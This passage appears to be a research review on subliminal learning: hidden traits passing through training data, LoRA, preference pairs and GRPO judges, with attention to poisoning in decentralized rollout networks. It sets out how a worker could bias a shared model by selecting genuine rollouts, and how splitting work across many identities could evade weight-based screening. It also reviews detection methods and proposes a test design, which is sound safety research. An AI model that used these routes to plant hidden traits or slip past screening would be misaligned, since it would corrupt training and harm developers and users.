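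They recommend preference pairs over single answers because single answers tend to be less varied and to together push the model toward some other behavior. A GRPO group is structured like a preference pair, since training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. A rollout worker could in principle use the same score to choose which of its correct and wrong answers to submit.

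An attacker who supplies some of the rollouts would have much less influence than in these experiments, where the students trained only on selected pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 5% of a dataset gives an average score 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing the best of eight samples gives 1.42. If an attacker supplies 20% of the rollouts, each the best of eight, and the honest ones are unselected, the pool's average is 0.28 standard deviations above the mean. Whether a shift of that size changes a model's behavior depends on how long it continues and how strongly the honest rollouts counteract it, and none of these experiments measured either.

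### A dispute about low-rank fine-tuning

Most open experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank is the number of independent directions the addition can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen students on 10,000 number lists and found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

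They also found that the student's system prompt mattered a lot. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | none | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
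| "You are ChatGPT …" | "You are ChatGPT …" | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

So the same student could mention wolves in nearly every answer under one prompt and almost never under another. In tests with other animals, turning off the trained addition at just the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect.

The sensitivity to prompts is well supported, but the claim about LoRA seems too strong. Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't involve LoRA, and they also produced the effect in a small digit classifier. Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect in language models by training only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors. They also recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that hadn't changed the student at all, so the signal was in the data, and the training method determined whether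 the student learned it.

Later experiments on the same Qwen model had similar results. With 10,000 examples, tuning the learning rate was enough to transfer the trait at low ranks, but not at the highest rank or with full training. The highest rank and full training also transferred the trait when the student saw more data, though full training needed hundreds of thousands of examples. For a rollout network that trains all the weights, this is reassuring only about short attacks. A worker that sends 96 rollouts per round would need over 2,600 rounds to send 250,000.

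### Finding a trait that nobody has named

A trainer who counts traits has to know what to count. Two methods from the autumn of 2026 try to avoid this.

Hu and colleagues look for a system prompt that explains the data. They prove that, on average over enough unfiltered samples, no prompt predicts a teacher's output better than the one that produced it, so the best-fitting prompt should describe the trait. Searching directly for words works badly, so their method, SALVE, first adjusts a block of 128 vectors, used in place of the system prompt, until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model describe this block in words, and builds a readable prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

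SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. An older method that, like SALVE, asks the model to put a vector into words got 17 right, and seven methods that search for text in other ways got none. SALVE also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from preference data chosen by logit-linear selection, even when the selection used a different model. It is the most relevant method here because a worker that selects among genuine samples leaves the same kind of evidence. However, each animal test used 10,000 examples, and a worker that sends 96 rollouts per round would need about 104 rounds to supply that many.

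Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look at the weights instead. They have one teacher produce several datasets on different tasks and train a copy of the base model on each. The tasks change the weights in different ways, but the hidden trait should change them in nearly the same way every time. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between tasks, their estimate of the trait's direction is

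S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ suppresses directions in which the tasks disagree. A researcher can then exaggerate the resulting direction in a model to see which new topics appear in its output, or remove that direction from the weight change. In tests with animal preferences, exaggerating the direction made the animal come up in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

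The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening tool. It can miss a trait that affects only some tasks. They consider this mostly harmless, since such a trait wouldn't show up reliably in the student either. That reasoning applies less well to poisoning, where an attacker may want just one false sum or a behavior that appears only after a trigger. The trainer of a rollout network would have to keep each worker's rollouts separate and train extra copies of the model on them to use the method. An attacker who spread its work over many identities would leave too few rollouts under each name to screen.

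### A trait that travels through scores

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised training, where the student imitates given text, or from training on preference pairs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) reports the closest experiment to a rollout network, using GRPO. The student trains only on its own outputs, so the trait comes from the judge that scores them rather than from submitted rollouts.

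The students were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. They wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the lists were grouped in eights. In the main tests, the judge was a copy of the student's original model with a preference for a particular animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. Lists that broke the format, for example by naming an animal, got the lowest reward in their group.

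To separate the trait from the other effects of training, Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, they compared the probabilities the two students assigned to each animal's name. They did this for 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair. Two combinations failed a preliminary check, and 17 showed a shift toward the judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

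The shifts were small. Typically, the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired students, and often the animal that a student named hardly changed. The 29 other combinations don't rule out transfer, since some had only eight pairs of runs. With judges from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Judges biased toward rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect the students' answers in some cases.

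Kim and Choi's first-order calculation has the same form as the one for visible traits. A judge shifts the student's preference to the extent that its scores covary with how strongly each list affects that preference. A worker that chooses which rollouts to submit can also change this kind of covariance, even when a fixed rule computes the rewards. But their judge could score every output in every group, while a rollout worker controls only its own share of the pool. Their result applies more directly to networks where workers attach the rewards themselves and those rewards come from a model's judgment rather than a rule that anyone can recompute.

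### What a test in a rollout network would need

A direct test would train one shared policy with GRPO and rule-based rewards, using rollouts from several honest workers and one that selects which of its rollouts to submit. Every submitted rollout would have to be a genuine sample from the current policy. The selecting worker would choose rollouts to promote a preference unrelated to the training problems, while matching the honest workers' rewards and lengths separately for correct and wrong answers. The researchers would then ask the trained model about that preference in unrelated conversations, with several system prompts.

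In the comparison run, the same worker should draw the same number of samples but choose at random, or choose for the opposite preference, as in Kim and Choi's paired design. Varying the attacker share and the number of samples per rollout would show how quickly honest rollouts dilute the effect and how much sampling the attack requires. Repeating the runs with assigned seeds would show whether the bias disappears when the worker can't choose among samples.

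Such a test would take many runs. Kim and Choi used at least 16 pairs to establish each effect, even though their judge scored the entire pool. Blagoev and colleagues averaged five runs per attack, which was plenty to detect answers that doubled in length but would probably miss a hidden preference diluted by honest workers.
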